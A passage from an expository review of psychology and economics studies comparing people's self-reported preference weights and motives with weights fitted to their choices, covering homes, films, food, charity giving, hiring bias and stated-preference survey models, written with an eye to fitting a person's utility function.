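John and Edwards used each set of weights to price the 100 diamonds again, and correlated the results with the prices under the true weights. The median correlation was 0.94 for the students' reported weights and 0.97 for the weights fitted to their guesses. Equal weights on all four attributes gave 0.76, and carat alone gave 0.86. A bare ranking of the attributes did as well as the more detailed weights. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that clinicians and stockbrokers might report their weights correctly by reciting a formula from a textbook. The students couldn't have done that, because they had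 learned the rule from feedback alone.

Three of the nine students gave weights that didn't fit their own later guesses. All three gave cut the most weight, although it was the second most important attribute in the rule. John and Edwards suggest that these students, whose guesses followed what they had learned, may have been stating a general belief about real diamonds when they gave their weights. With only nine students, the experiment can't show how common this is.

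### A hundred choices between homes or films

Unlike a price rule, a preference between homes has no right answer. The largest set of studies on preferences is reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), by Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson, Hedy Kober and M. J. Crockett. They recruited 300 Americans online for each of three studies, and between 235 and 251 remained after checks on attention and understanding. In one study, everyone chose between the same pairs of homes to rent, and in another, each person saw different pairs. In the third, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked.

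Each person made 100 choices between two options, with nine attributes of each option shown in a table, and had to wait seven seconds before each choice. People were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, they rated each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about, and named the one they had used most.

Morris and colleagues considered the full weighted sum and three shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. Some of the shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods. A program fitted all six to each person's choices and calculated how probable each one was. It identified the full weighted sum as the method of only 40% of people. The researchers tested the program on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they had set. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their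 weights almost perfectly.

The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Same, for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
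| People who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. The second row leaves these people out because someone who decides on price alone only has to say "price" to get a correlation of 1. The scoring also made a high correlation easier for them to get. Morris and colleagues averaged the fitted weights over the six methods, weighting each method by its probability, and averaged the three kinds of report in the same way. So if a person's choices pointed to a single attribute, the score depended mostly on which attribute they had named, even if they had also rated several others as important. The researchers say that other ways of scoring gave similar results.

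The third row matters most to an analyst. Most people ignore several of the nine attributes, so they could score well just by knowing which ones they ignored, like the tenant who scored 0.94. That knowledge helps much less when the comparison covers only the three attributes that count most. The correlations for homes remain high even then, so people knew something about how they weighed the attributes they used. They did less well with films, possibly because films with good dialogue also tend to have good plots, which makes it harder to fit separate weights to the two.

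People were much worse at describing how they had decided. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, which is well above the 17% expected from guessing, but most people still got some part of it wrong. Those who had used a given shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who had not. A tenant is therefore more reliable when she says that size counts most than when she says that she weighs everything up. An analyst who needs to know whether she would accept a terrible commute for slightly more space should offer her that choice instead of relying on her description of her method.

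### People who watched the same choices

The outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's comparison had only a general description of the situation. Morris and colleagues set a harder test by pairing each of more than 400 new participants with someone from the earlier studies and showing them all 100 of that person's choices. These observers had to press the button for each option the person had chosen, so that they repeated the person's actions. They then answered the same questions about the person's weights and method, and earned more money the more accurate they were. The original participants had received no bonus for accuracy.

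The choosers still did better than the observers. Their reports' average correlation with the fitted weights was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, where the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. The choosers were also more likely to name the whole method correctly, by 24% to 35%, though the statistical evidence for this advantage was weaker.

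The result is good evidence that people know something about their choices that outsiders can't easily see. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge most likely comes from direct introspection, but they accept that people might instead rely on memories of earlier choices or on a private theory, such as "I'm someone who would hate a small home". They found two signs against these alternatives. Observers of similar age, race and gender to the chooser did no better than other observers, and people with more experience of renting homes or watching films did not report their weights more accurately.

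An analyst fitting a utility function, however, runs a program on the 100 choices instead of watching them and forming an impression. The study marked both groups against that program's output. Choosers can therefore be far better than observers at stating weights and still add nothing to what the program has already estimated from the same choices. The comparison settles a dispute in psychology about where self-knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show whether the choosers' reports would have improved any forecast.

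Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to guess the average correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, compared with actual figures of 0.80 and 0.86. Three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher. Senior faculty guessed lowest, averaging 0.32. The same experts predicted that 36% of people would name their whole method, which was almost exactly right. Their low expectations were therefore specific to weights, where older studies had found discouraging results.

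### Whose reports to trust, and in what conditions

People's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues checked whether some choice methods were easier to report than others, whether the program had fitted some people's choices badly, and whether some people had misunderstood the questions. Together, these three factors explained at most about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Tests of attention and reasoning didn't predict accuracy, and neither did a questionnaire on how well people thought they understood themselves.

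Part of this spread must be random error, since each person's score rests on nine pairs of numbers. An analyst can't identify reliable reporters by asking who has good insight. The only evident way is to compare a person's reports with their choices on attributes where there are plenty of choices, and to trust their reports on other attributes according to how well the two match. This assumes that someone who is accurate about size will also be accurate about noise or neighbours.

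The conditions were also close to ideal. The tables listed every attribute and its value, but real flats don't come with such a list. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has spelled it out. The choices had little or no consequence, and people reported their weights only after making all of them, so the studies did not test whether people can describe a choice as they make it. The program assumed that each person kept the same weights and method throughout. If that was wrong, the researchers argue, the error would add noise and make people's scores lower than their true accuracy. That may be right for choices between tables of attributes, but the accuracy of a tenant walking through a flat could still be below 0.80.

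People may also be less accurate about social choices, where they have reasons not to know or admit what motivated them. Carlson has studied prosocial motives separately.

These studies also differ from annotated choices in how they collected explanations. Participants gave one set of ratings for all 100 choices, on scales that listed the attributes. They had first described in their own words how they chose, but the article doesn't analyse those descriptions. A tenant who types a reason after each viewing has no list to prompt her, and her reason may apply only to that flat. High accuracy on the scales therefore supports using scales, but it is weaker evidence that the free comments the proposal would collect are accurate.

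### How much of the disagreement is noise

In contrast, Farber's student thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), found little match between the weights people reported and those fitted to their food choices. Farber had 471 students and paid adults make 27 choices between two foods that varied on nine nutritional and sensory attributes, and also rank the attributes directly. Only 12.9% of people ranked first the attribute that counted most in their choices, compared with 11% expected from guessing. More than half (53.8%) could not be classified as using any systematic strategy, and people who knew more about food were more likely to use one. Farber concludes that people have limited insight into their food choices, and that these choices are more complex than those in other domains.

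Twenty-seven choices may be too few to fit nine weights. Morris and colleagues asked for 100 because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights and method accurately took a large number. For a rough comparison, suppose a shopper's four heaviest weights are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the rest are zero, and each attribute favours one food or the other by 0.5 at random. With 27 choices, the fitted weights will put her two heaviest attributes in the right order only about two times in three. With 100 choices, they will do so nearly four times in five. In the shorter study, a shopper who knew her own priorities perfectly would therefore seem to have those two attributes in the wrong order about a third of the time, even without errors involving the other attributes.

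That is a lot of noise, but not enough to bring the matches down to 12.9%. It would also have little effect on the results for anyone who decided on a single attribute. If attributes vary independently, the chance that some particular other attribute points the same way in all 27 choices is less than one in a hundred million, so the fitted weights would identify the right one. If half of Farber's participants had chosen by one attribute and known it, as many of those choosing homes did, at least half would have matched. Either few people choose food that way, or they don't know that they do. People may also have ranked what matters to them in food generally, but chosen what they fancied from each pair. An undergraduate thesis with so few choices per person is weak evidence against self-knowledge, but it does show that applying the figures for homes to food would be risky.

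Cash and Oppenheimer measured the noise directly by testing people twice. In their first study, 239 people imagined buying a house. They made 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and then divided 100% among the attributes according to how much each had counted. A day or two later, they made 14 new choices and reported their weights again. To fit usable weights to so few choices, the program started with the pattern in the whole sample and adjusted it to each person.

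The correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.54 on the first day, much lower than in Morris's studies of homes. But the fitted weights did not agree well with themselves. Their correlation between the two days was 0.47, while for the reported weights it was 0.76. Two unsteady measures can't correlate highly with each other, even if they measure the same thing. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two repeat correlations:

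0.54 / √(0.47 × 0.76) = 0.90

If this estimate is right, most of the apparent error was noise. But 0.90 is a rough figure, because the correction assumes that random errors in the two measures are unrelated, and people may have remembered the percentages they gave the day before.

Noise in the fitted weights can come from the program or from the person. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated what the second day's fitted weights would have been if people had always chosen the home their first day's choices implied they would like best. The correlation between the days would then have been 0.75. They attribute most of the shortfall to people applying their preferences inconsistently. If they are right, the tenant's report is a steadier guide to her weights than about two dozen of her choices. But steadiness is only weak evidence that the report is accurate, because a person could repeat the same folk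 theory every day.

Forecasts provide a better test, and Cash and Oppenheimer checked how often each set of first-day weights picked the home that people took.

| Weights from the first day | First-day choices predicted | Second-day choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 14 choices | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Reported | 82.5% | 81.5% |

Guessing would give 33%. The fitted weights did much better on the choices used to fit them, but most of that advantage disappeared on new choices. A single report, which takes a minute or two, predicted the next day's choices almost as well as 14 choices did.

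Both forecasts, including the one from reported weights, relied on the person's choices to identify which level of each attribute they liked best. Crude weights can also forecast well, as the equal weights on diamonds did, so a success rate of 81.5% doesn't prove that people know their own weights precisely. Cash and Oppenheimer tested the two sets of weights separately, so their comparison doesn't show how well the two would forecast together, which is what the proposal depends on.

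### Whether rating and choosing use the same weights

Amos Tversky describes a large body of evidence against an assumption made so far, that the tenant uses the same weights when she chooses and when she answers questions. People give systematically different answers when asked for their preferences in ways that should be equivalent. A tenant might choose the larger of two flats, yet name a higher rent for the one nearer to work when asked what each is worth. Under the classical theory, she has a settled order of preference, so the method should make no difference.

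If attributes count differently when people rate and when they choose, a gap between reported and fitted weights does not necessarily mean that people lack self-knowledge. The tenant may be accurately reporting the weights she uses when she thinks about flats in general. The early studies mostly compared reports with ratings or estimates, such as those made by Slovic's brokers, while the studies by Morris and by Cash and Oppenheimer compared reports with choices, so the two groups' correlations may not measure quite the same thing.

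The form of the report seems to matter less. Cash and Oppenheimer also had people rate each attribute's importance from 1 to 9, and these ratings correlated with the fitted weights at 0.50 on the first day, about as well as the percentages did. In a second diamond experiment, John and Edwards also asked students how much money a standard improvement in each attribute was worth, and how much of the most important attribute would make up for it. In most cases, the answers led to much the same prices as direct weights. But those students were describing a rule they had learned, which may be more stable than a taste. It is safer for an analyst forecasting choices to ask people how much each attribute counted in the choices they have just made, as both recent studies did, than to ask how important it is in general.

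### Using choices as the standard of truth

Any study that correlates reported weights with fitted weights takes the fitted weights as the truth. But fitting weights requires assuming a planner, meaning a model of how people turn weights into choices, and the same report can count as accurate under one assumption and mistaken under another. Morris and colleagues argue that older studies underrated people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, when many people take shortcuts.

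*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* found a similar dependence when it grouped people by the policies they described. For people whose stated policy was close to a simple weighted sum, forecasts from their reported weights agreed closely with forecasts from a fitted weighted sum. Agreement was much weaker for people who said the weight they gave one attribute varied with the others. For example, a broker's report that debt matters only when sales are falling will disagree with a fitted weighted sum even if the report is true, because a simple weighted sum cannot represent that rule.

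A bias that affects the choices themselves is a more serious problem. Suppose the tenant cares twice as much about commute as about size, but every listing opens with a large photograph of the living room, which leads her to give size more weight when she chooses. The program will fit a weight of 2 on size and 1 on commute. The study will then record her as lacking insight if she says that commute matters twice as much to her, and as accurate if the photographs have influenced her without her realising it and she says that size matters more. An analyst who combines that "accurate" report with her choices will get the same wrong weights and be more confident in them.

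By this measure, a report can do no better than match what the choices already imply, so high correlations are evidence that a report can substitute for many choices, but not that it can correct them. A substitute is still useful because few people will spend at least 12 minutes making choices, as Morris's participants did, for every kind of decision an assistant might have to make for them. When a person's record is short, or every flat they have seen offered the same trade-off, a report can supply a ratio that would otherwise take a longer and more varied set of choices to find. The studies support this use if the person resembles the participants and the attributes are ones people attend to. They give an analyst no reason to prefer the report when it conflicts with a long and varied record of choices.

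To show that a report can correct choices, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from those choices. In the second diamond experiment, the standard was a rule John and Edwards taught four students for pricing diamonds in which good colour usually went with poor clarity, and a good cut with a low carat score. Two students hardly learned to guess the prices, yet the weights they reported afterwards were closer to the true rule than the weights fitted to their guesses. They seem to have known more about the rule than they managed to apply. For a third student the fitted weights were better, and for the fourth it made no difference. Two students are far too few to establish anything general, and they were reporting what they knew about prices rather than what they wanted, but their results are the kind of evidence the proposal needs.

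Enjoyment is another standard for real preferences. In *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2023) had people choose between songs and then listen to the three songs in their final choice. People whose reported and fitted weights were further apart tended to have chosen a song they enjoyed less than the best of the three. The correlation was 0.20, so the gap between the weights accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. This could be because people who know their own tastes choose better, or because people who choose carelessly end up with both worse songs and fitted weights that don't match their reported ones. To separate these explanations, researchers could find cases where someone's reported weights favour one song and their fitted weights another, play the person both songs, and record which one they enjoy more.

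## Studies of motives that affect how people see themselves

People may be less willing to admit that they kept money they could have given to charity, or that they hired a man because he was a man, than to say which of two songs they enjoyed more. The high accuracy that *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found for choices of homes and films may not extend to such motives, which people have reason to hide from an analyst or from themselves.

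### Money for oneself or for a charity

Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, had people make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. One amount could be up to six times the other. Their model has a single weight, α, which is how much a dollar for the charity counts compared with a dollar for the chooser:

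difference in utility = money for self − α × money for charity

Someone with an α of 1 chooses whichever amount is larger. Someone with an α of 0.5 values $6 for the charity as much as $3 for themselves, so they will give up $2 to send it but not $4. The researchers fitted α to each person's choices. People also adjusted the proportions of two coloured bars to report how much they had wanted to earn money for themselves and for the charity.

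For comparison, the same people made 52 choices between two kinds of gift card for themselves, where self-image hardly matters. The correlations between reported and fitted preferences ranged from 0.83 to 0.90 across both kinds of choice. Thirty of the 67 participants had also reported their preferences before making any choices, when they couldn't yet have inferred them from their choices in the task. Those reports were about as accurate.

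These figures make the match look a little better than it is. The task can't measure an α below about one sixth, because anyone that selfish keeps the money every time, and to explain her choices accurately she only has to say that she wanted it for herself. The samples are also small. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 among 30 people is about 0.67 to 0.92. Carlson, Yu and Crockett (2020) describe a similar match among 71 people in *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, but the two samples may overlap.

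*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, a 2025 preprint by Carlson, Zoh, Morris and Crockett, reports a much larger test. Its five experiments, with 2,191 people, again compared how much people said they wanted different outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. People's self-reports correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than the guesses of a separate group of observers.

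Observers may be a weak standard for this kind of motive. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025), in *People Are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*, found that people doubt the motives behind other people's public good deeds more than the motives behind their own, though not when they evaluate the two together. This wouldn't change the correlations if every observer underrated choosers' motives by the same amount. But if some observers are more cynical than others, the observers' guesses will fit less well, and the choosers will look more insightful than they are.

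In the last two experiments, the researchers changed people's social preferences, and the reports changed too. This is better evidence than a high correlation, because a person who only repeats a fixed belief about herself, such as "I'm a generous person", would have given the same report as before.

However, the preprint also found that people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to distort how much they wanted to help others. This kind of bias can occur even when correlations are strong.

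The size of the distortion matters when estimating a utility function. Suppose a woman's α is 0.25, but she thinks it ought to be 0.5 and reports 0.4. If she can have $10 or send the charity $30, she prefers the $10 under her true weight, because 10 − 0.25 × 30 is 2.5. Under the reported weight, 10 − 0.4 × 30 is −2, so the analyst will expect her to choose the donation.

An analyst who knew how such reports go wrong could correct them. Say that people who fall short typically report a weight 60% of the way from the true one to their standard, a figure invented for the example. If the woman has also stated her standard, the analyst can work back to her true weight:

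(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25

Dividing by 0.4 to make the correction also makes any random error in her report two and a half times as large. And if people shifted their reports all the way to their standards, she would report 0.5, the same as someone who lives up to her standard.

### How people remember selfish choices

The direction of the error is clearer in experiments on memory. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, had people divide money with five anonymous strangers, one after another. The researchers later surprised them by asking what share they had given on average, and paid them for accuracy. In the last four of the five experiments, people had also said what was the largest share the person dividing the money could acceptably keep, so the researchers could separate those who gave less than they themselves thought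 fair from everyone else.

The table shows how much people overstated what they had given. Each figure is an effect size, the average error relative to how much the errors varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiment | People who fell short of their own standard | People who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, bonus for a roughly correct answer | 0.54 | 0.02 |
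| Online, bonus that shrank with every point of error | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Online, free choice | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Online, forced choice, felt some responsibility | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Online, forced choice, felt no responsibility | 0.05 | 0.03 |

None of the figures in the right-hand column differs reliably from zero, even for people who gave little but thought giving little was fair. So low giving alone doesn't seem to produce the error.

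If people who forgot what they gave were guessing that they had followed their own standard, those who gave more than their standard should have remembered giving less than they did. They showed no such tendency. Stingy choices might also be harder to remember accurately, or the bias could arise because someone who gave nothing can only err upwards. To check this, the researchers had new participants enter the same amounts that earlier participants had chosen, and told them they were not responsible for those amounts. Those who entered the amounts of people who had fallen short of their standard showed no significant bias (0.11), while the original choosers had a bias of 0.42.

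Feeling responsible therefore seems to matter, although the last two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers did not randomly assign who would feel responsible under forced choice, and they acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People might also have remembered correctly and lied. Carlson and colleagues think this less likely, because the choices were anonymous, participants would not meet their partners again, an experimenter would check the answer, and a false answer cost money. Scores on a questionnaire measuring the wish to look good also had little or no relation to people's answers. Lying is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though it can't be ruled out.

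An analyst already has a record of what the person gave, so they don't need the person to remember the amount correctly, but a false memory may still distort the person's explanation. A woman who gave 20% and remembers giving 35% will explain a choice she didn't make, as people do when an experimenter secretly swaps the photograph they chose, though in her case nobody has tricked her. Showing her the record before asking for her reasons should help, but it might also lead her to look for an excuse.

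### Qualifications that fit the decision

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of how people search for respectable reasons for their decisions. Participants made hiring and college admissions decisions, and the candidates' gender or race influenced their choices, sometimes in favour of the participants' own group and sometimes another. They justified these choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

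In one study, men chose between a man and a woman to manage a construction company. One finalist had more education and the other had more experience. The men tended to favour the male finalist whichever advantage he had, and they treated education as more important when he had more of it. Norton and colleagues argue that changing the importance of a qualification in this way lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

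This is a serious problem for the proposal, because an analyst most needs a report when choices can't separate two motives. Suppose an evaluator chose the man over the woman 88% of the time, and in every pair the man had more education and the woman more experience. Under the choice formula, d is 2 in the man's favour. Either gender or education may account for all of that difference, but the evaluator says it was education and the analyst believes him.

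The evaluator's choices so far fit two motives, education and gender. Now the woman has more education and the man more experience. If education was the real motive, the evaluator will choose the man only 12% of the time. If gender was, he will choose the man 88% of the time and explain that experience matters most. The salad buyer's answer could have settled a similar question, but she had no particular reason to prefer one answer to the other. The evaluator does, because education is an acceptable motive and gender is not.

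An analyst can guard against this by swapping the names on otherwise identical files and checking whether the stated criterion changes. Asking the evaluator for his criteria before he sees any candidates would also stop him from fitting them to his favourite. But asking him might change which candidate he prefers, as with the posters that people took home.

### Motives measured by stories and by questionnaires

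Some psychologists think people can't discover their most important motives through introspection. They call these implicit motives, and usually study three: the needs for achievement, for affiliation (close and friendly relations) and for power over others. Researchers measure these motives through stories rather than by asking people about them. They show people pictures, have them write a story about each one, and count certain themes. If a character stays up all night to beat a record, the writer scores a point for achievement.

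In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that stories and questionnaires measure different kinds of motive. They thought that story scores predict what people do over long periods when nobody is directing them, such as how their careers develop, while questionnaires predict what people choose when a situation makes them think about what sort of person they are.

The two measures are only weakly correlated. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 56 samples, Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss found correlations of about 0.13 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power.

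Critics of the story measure have long complained that it is unreliable, since one person's score can vary a lot from picture to picture. This noise would lower the correlations, but probably not enough to explain why they are so low. If repeated story scores correlated at 0.5 and repeated questionnaire scores at 0.8, the correction applied earlier to Cash and Oppenheimer's data would raise a correlation of 0.13 only to 0.21.

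The stories may reveal what a person wants, or just what comes readily to mind, which could depend on the films she has seen lately. Questionnaires are about deliberate goals, so the two methods might disagree even if both measured perfectly. The low correlations between story and questionnaire scores would show that people don't know their own motives only if the story scores were known to be accurate, which is disputed. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* argues more generally that motives such as achievement are ways of interpreting behaviour, not direct causes of it. On that view, the useful question is which score predicts which outcomes better.

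If McClelland and his co-authors are right, high accuracy in choice experiments could mislead an analyst. Those experiments ask people to choose deliberately between described options, and questionnaires should predict that kind of choice well. A utility function fitted to such choices and to questionnaire answers might predict whether a woman accepts a job offer but miss what keeps drawing her into arguments with every employer. It would not be robust, because it would fail to predict her choices in situations unlike those used to fit it.

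### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

Research on implicit attitudes has been more favorable to the idea that people know themselves. The Implicit Association Test compares how fast someone sorts words and pictures when one key stands for both "young" and "good", for instance, with how fast they sort them when it stands for both "old" and "good". Many psychologists took the scores as evidence of attitudes that people didn't know they had, partly because the scores matched people's stated attitudes poorly.

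In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five such tests about social groups before taking them. Each person's predictions closely matched the pattern of their results, with typical correlations above 0.5. Their statements of how warmly they felt towards the groups matched the results much less well.

The wording of a question can make people seem unaware of their own attitudes when they aren't. Someone may notice that she has a quick negative reaction to old people, disapprove of it, and truthfully say that she has nothing against them. She is describing the attitude she endorses, and she would mention her first reaction only if asked about it.

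Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi later ran stricter tests in eight studies with about 8,000 people. Participants could still predict their own scores on a wide range of topics, and did so far better than observers who knew only basic demographic facts about them, such as age and gender. But accuracy varied greatly between people and topics, and the predictions matched participants' stated attitudes more closely than their test scores. Morris and Kurdi conclude that people probably combine some introspection with inference from other things they know about themselves.

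Even a perfect prediction would give an analyst only part of what they need, because the test measures speed at a sorting task and its scores only weakly predict other behaviour. The evaluator at the construction company might know that he warms to men more quickly without knowing that this decided whom he hired.

### Not knowing, self-deception and concealment

A person may give a false report of a motive for three reasons. She may not know the motive, as with the shoppers who chose stockings by position. She may have deceived herself, as people seem to when they remember selfish choices as fairer than they were. Or she may know the motive and conceal it. Small and Cook's *Using Interviews to Understand Why* lists five problems for interviewers: deception, errors of recall, and biases towards explanations that sound reasonable, that make an act look intended, or that name only one motive.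 The first is concealment, but the other four could arise from ignorance or self-deception.

Anonymity and payment for accuracy affect the three errors differently:

| Error | Does the person believe her report? | What anonymity can do | What payment for accuracy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | Yes | Very little | Make her think harder, which helps only if the information is there |
| Self-deception | Yes | Little, because she is her own audience | Reduce it, probably without removing it |
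| Concealment | No | A lot, if she trusts it | A lot, if someone can check the answer and the sum outweighs the embarrassment |

The memory experiments are the best evidence on whether paying people for accuracy reduces self-deception. In the laboratory, where any roughly correct answer earned the bonus, 58 of the 69 people who fell short of their standard made at least a small error. Online, where each percentage point of error cost money, 64 of 143 did. The bias remained in both experiments. The stronger incentive online may have reduced errors, but the experiments also differed in setting and participants.

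Many people admit to unflattering motives when the setting is impersonal. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes an experiment in which players decided how much to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers asked 568 players which of four motives described them best. Of these, 54% chose the selfish one, 6% said they were competing with the others, 28% said they wanted fairness, and 12% said they wanted the group to do well.

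The researchers treat the 60% as a lower limit because they assume people would lie only to look better. That is reasonable, though some players may have chosen "selfish" because they thought a game about money called for it. The percentages also don't show whether the players who called themselves selfish contributed least.

Open questions give people more room to choose a presentable reason. In the giving experiment described in *It’s not you (well, it is a bit you), it’s me*, participants explained why they had or hadn't donated to a charity they had picked. In an exploratory analysis, GPT-4 sorted 960 comments, putting 196 entries under financial need, personal gain or maximising earnings, and 192 under the charity's ineffectiveness.

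Some of those 192 complaints may have been sincere and others excuses. An analyst can tell them apart by removing the problem that the person complained about. A man who keeps his money because a charity is wasteful should donate when offered one that isn't. If he then objects to something trivial about the second charity, he probably cares much more about keeping his money than about efficiency.

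*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews experiments in which people avoid information, distort memories and look for excuses to protect a valued identity. The wish to protect an identity can also lead people to tell the truth. For example, someone who prides herself on honesty may admit to a selfish motive that another person would hide.

An analyst who wants to fit one person's utility function cannot offer that person complete anonymity, because her reports and choices have to stay linked. The most the analyst can do is replace the person's name with a code number. This hides her identity from her neighbours but would not change the reasons she gives herself.

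### Whether rationalization is useful

A false explanation of a past choice may still help an analyst understand later ones. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman writes that a person who rationalizes first acts, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and often adopts them as her own.

Cushman argues that rationalization is a useful fiction because habits, instincts and social norms guide behaviour alongside reasoning, and they often contain good information that a person can't reason with directly. Suppose the salad buyer eats salad only because her family always did. When a colleague asks why, she says that it's healthy. Her explanation is false, but salad may well be healthy, and wanting to be healthy may be good for her. Now that she has put this into words, she can use it to choose a breakfast that her family never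 ate.

He compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning. On this account, the salad buyer infers a reward function from her own behaviour, as an analyst would. Her answer then adds little evidence about why she bought salad, because she derived it from the same purchases the analyst uses and the same assumption that she acted sensibly. An analyst who treats her answer and her purchases as separate evidence will count the purchases twice. But if she adopts the motive she made up, her answer can predict her next choices better than her past choices could.

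How often people keep the desires they invent therefore matters. Follow-up studies of choice blindness found that some of the preferences people were misled into thinking they had expressed carried over to later choices. But the students who gave reasons before choosing a poster seem to have gone back to their old tastes within weeks.

In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that he overlooks how common and harmful rationalization is in the ordinary, pejorative sense of making up reasons to defend conclusions that suit us. If the construction company's evaluator prefers the man, credits education for his choice and then adopts that belief, he gains no wisdom from his bias, only a false theory about what makes a good manager, which he may pass on to whoever hires next.

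Cushman's argument requires only that rationalizing be useful on average, not that every rationalization be true. How useful it is depends on where the behaviour came from. A habit that has served a family well for decades is a better source of beliefs than a prejudice or a passing temptation. The analyst usually can't tell from the explanation which of these produced the behaviour.

### Motives people act on and motives they endorse

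When a person's report of her motives disagrees with her choices, the report may still accurately describe what she thinks should motivate her. Suppose a woman says that nobody dividing money should keep more than 60%, and then keeps 80% all five times she divides it. Her operative motives, the ones that guide her choices, favour giving 20%, but she endorses giving at least 40%.

One argument for learning the motives that drove her choices is that she made those choices with real money, while nobody was watching, and could have given 40% at any time. She gave up nothing by stating a standard, and she may have picked it up from people whose approval she wants. An assistant that gave away 40% of her money because of that one sentence would be overriding her repeated decisions.

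However, choices also reflect temptations that people would rather not have, as when a man smokes but wants to quit. The memory experiments give some support to taking people's own standards seriously. People who met their standards remembered their giving accurately, while people who fell short and felt responsible did not. People who cared nothing for their standards would have no need to misremember.

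But she might care more about believing she is fair than about being fair. If so, she would most like an assistant that gives 20% and never shows her the accounts. Her choices and her statement can't rule this out, and the misremembering is equally consistent with it.

It makes more sense to estimate two separate functions than to average them, using the operative one to forecast what she will do and consulting the endorsed one before acting for her. An averaged function, under which she gives 30%, would predict her behaviour badly and also fall short of what she says she owes.

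The analyst could test how firmly the participant holds the standard she endorses by letting her set a rule for future divisions before she sees the money. If she commits to giving 40%, the standard has at least changed what she does with real money. The rule should apply every time, because if a generous rule seldom took effect, she could feel fair while giving up little money.

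## Surveys and market research that combine reports with choices

For decades, economists and market researchers have asked people what they would choose in situations they have not yet faced, usually by describing products or journeys that may not exist and asking which they would take. They call these answers stated preferences, and they call what people actually bought or did revealed preferences. They also ask people which features they ignored, how much each feature matters, and why they bought what they did. Their clients want to know how many cars or train tickets they will sell, so the researchers have a practical reason to test whether the answers to these questions improve a forecast.

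### Combining real and hypothetical choices

Choices in real markets often don't show how much people care about each of two things. Longer journeys, for example, tend to cost more and take more time, so a record of trips may not show whether travellers mind the cost or the time. In a survey, a researcher can offer people a slow, expensive train and a fast, cheap one.

Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, proposed fitting one model to both kinds of choice while allowing for bias and random error in the hypothetical ones. The model assumes that people make the same trade-offs in a survey as in the market, so the attributes that appear in both have the same weights. It adds separate terms for whatever affects only one kind of choice, such as a habit of favouring the first option on a questionnaire. It also lets the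 two kinds of choice differ in how erratic they are, through a noise scale, μ, that multiplies utility differences in the survey:

chance of choosing A in the survey = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × d))

If μ is below 1, people choose less consistently in the survey than in the market. The analyst looks for the weights and the value of μ that make all the recorded choices most probable.

The tenant's real choices were all between a flat that was better by 0.5 on size and one that was better by 0.4 on commute. She took the larger flat 65% of the time, which fits many pairs of weights. A survey then offers her flats that differ only in size, by 0.5, and she picks the larger one 62% of the time. When the flats differ only in commute, also by 0.5, she picks the better one 56% of the time. Under the choice formula, these rates correspond to differences of 0.5 and 0.25, so size counts twice as much as commute.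 The only weights with that ratio that also fit her real choices are 2 and 1. If her survey answers were as consistent as her real choices, those weights would produce differences of 1 and 0.5 in the survey. The actual differences are half as large, so μ is 0.5.

The survey supplies the ratio of the weights, and the real choices supply their scale. An analyst who left out μ would have to fit one pair of weights to both sets of data, and the renter's careless survey answers would make her seem to care less about both attributes than she does. But μ can't correct a survey in which she makes different trade-offs than she does in real choices. If she gives space more weight in the survey than when she signs a lease, the forecast will use the wrong ratio.

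Respondents to such a survey do not have to explain their choices. The tenant could answer every question without knowing that size counts twice as much for her, just as she could rent flats without knowing it. Success with hypothetical choices is therefore not evidence that people know their motives, but it does show how an analyst can use a second, less trustworthy source of data to fill a gap in the first. The same equations would work with reported weights.

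### What the joint models predicted

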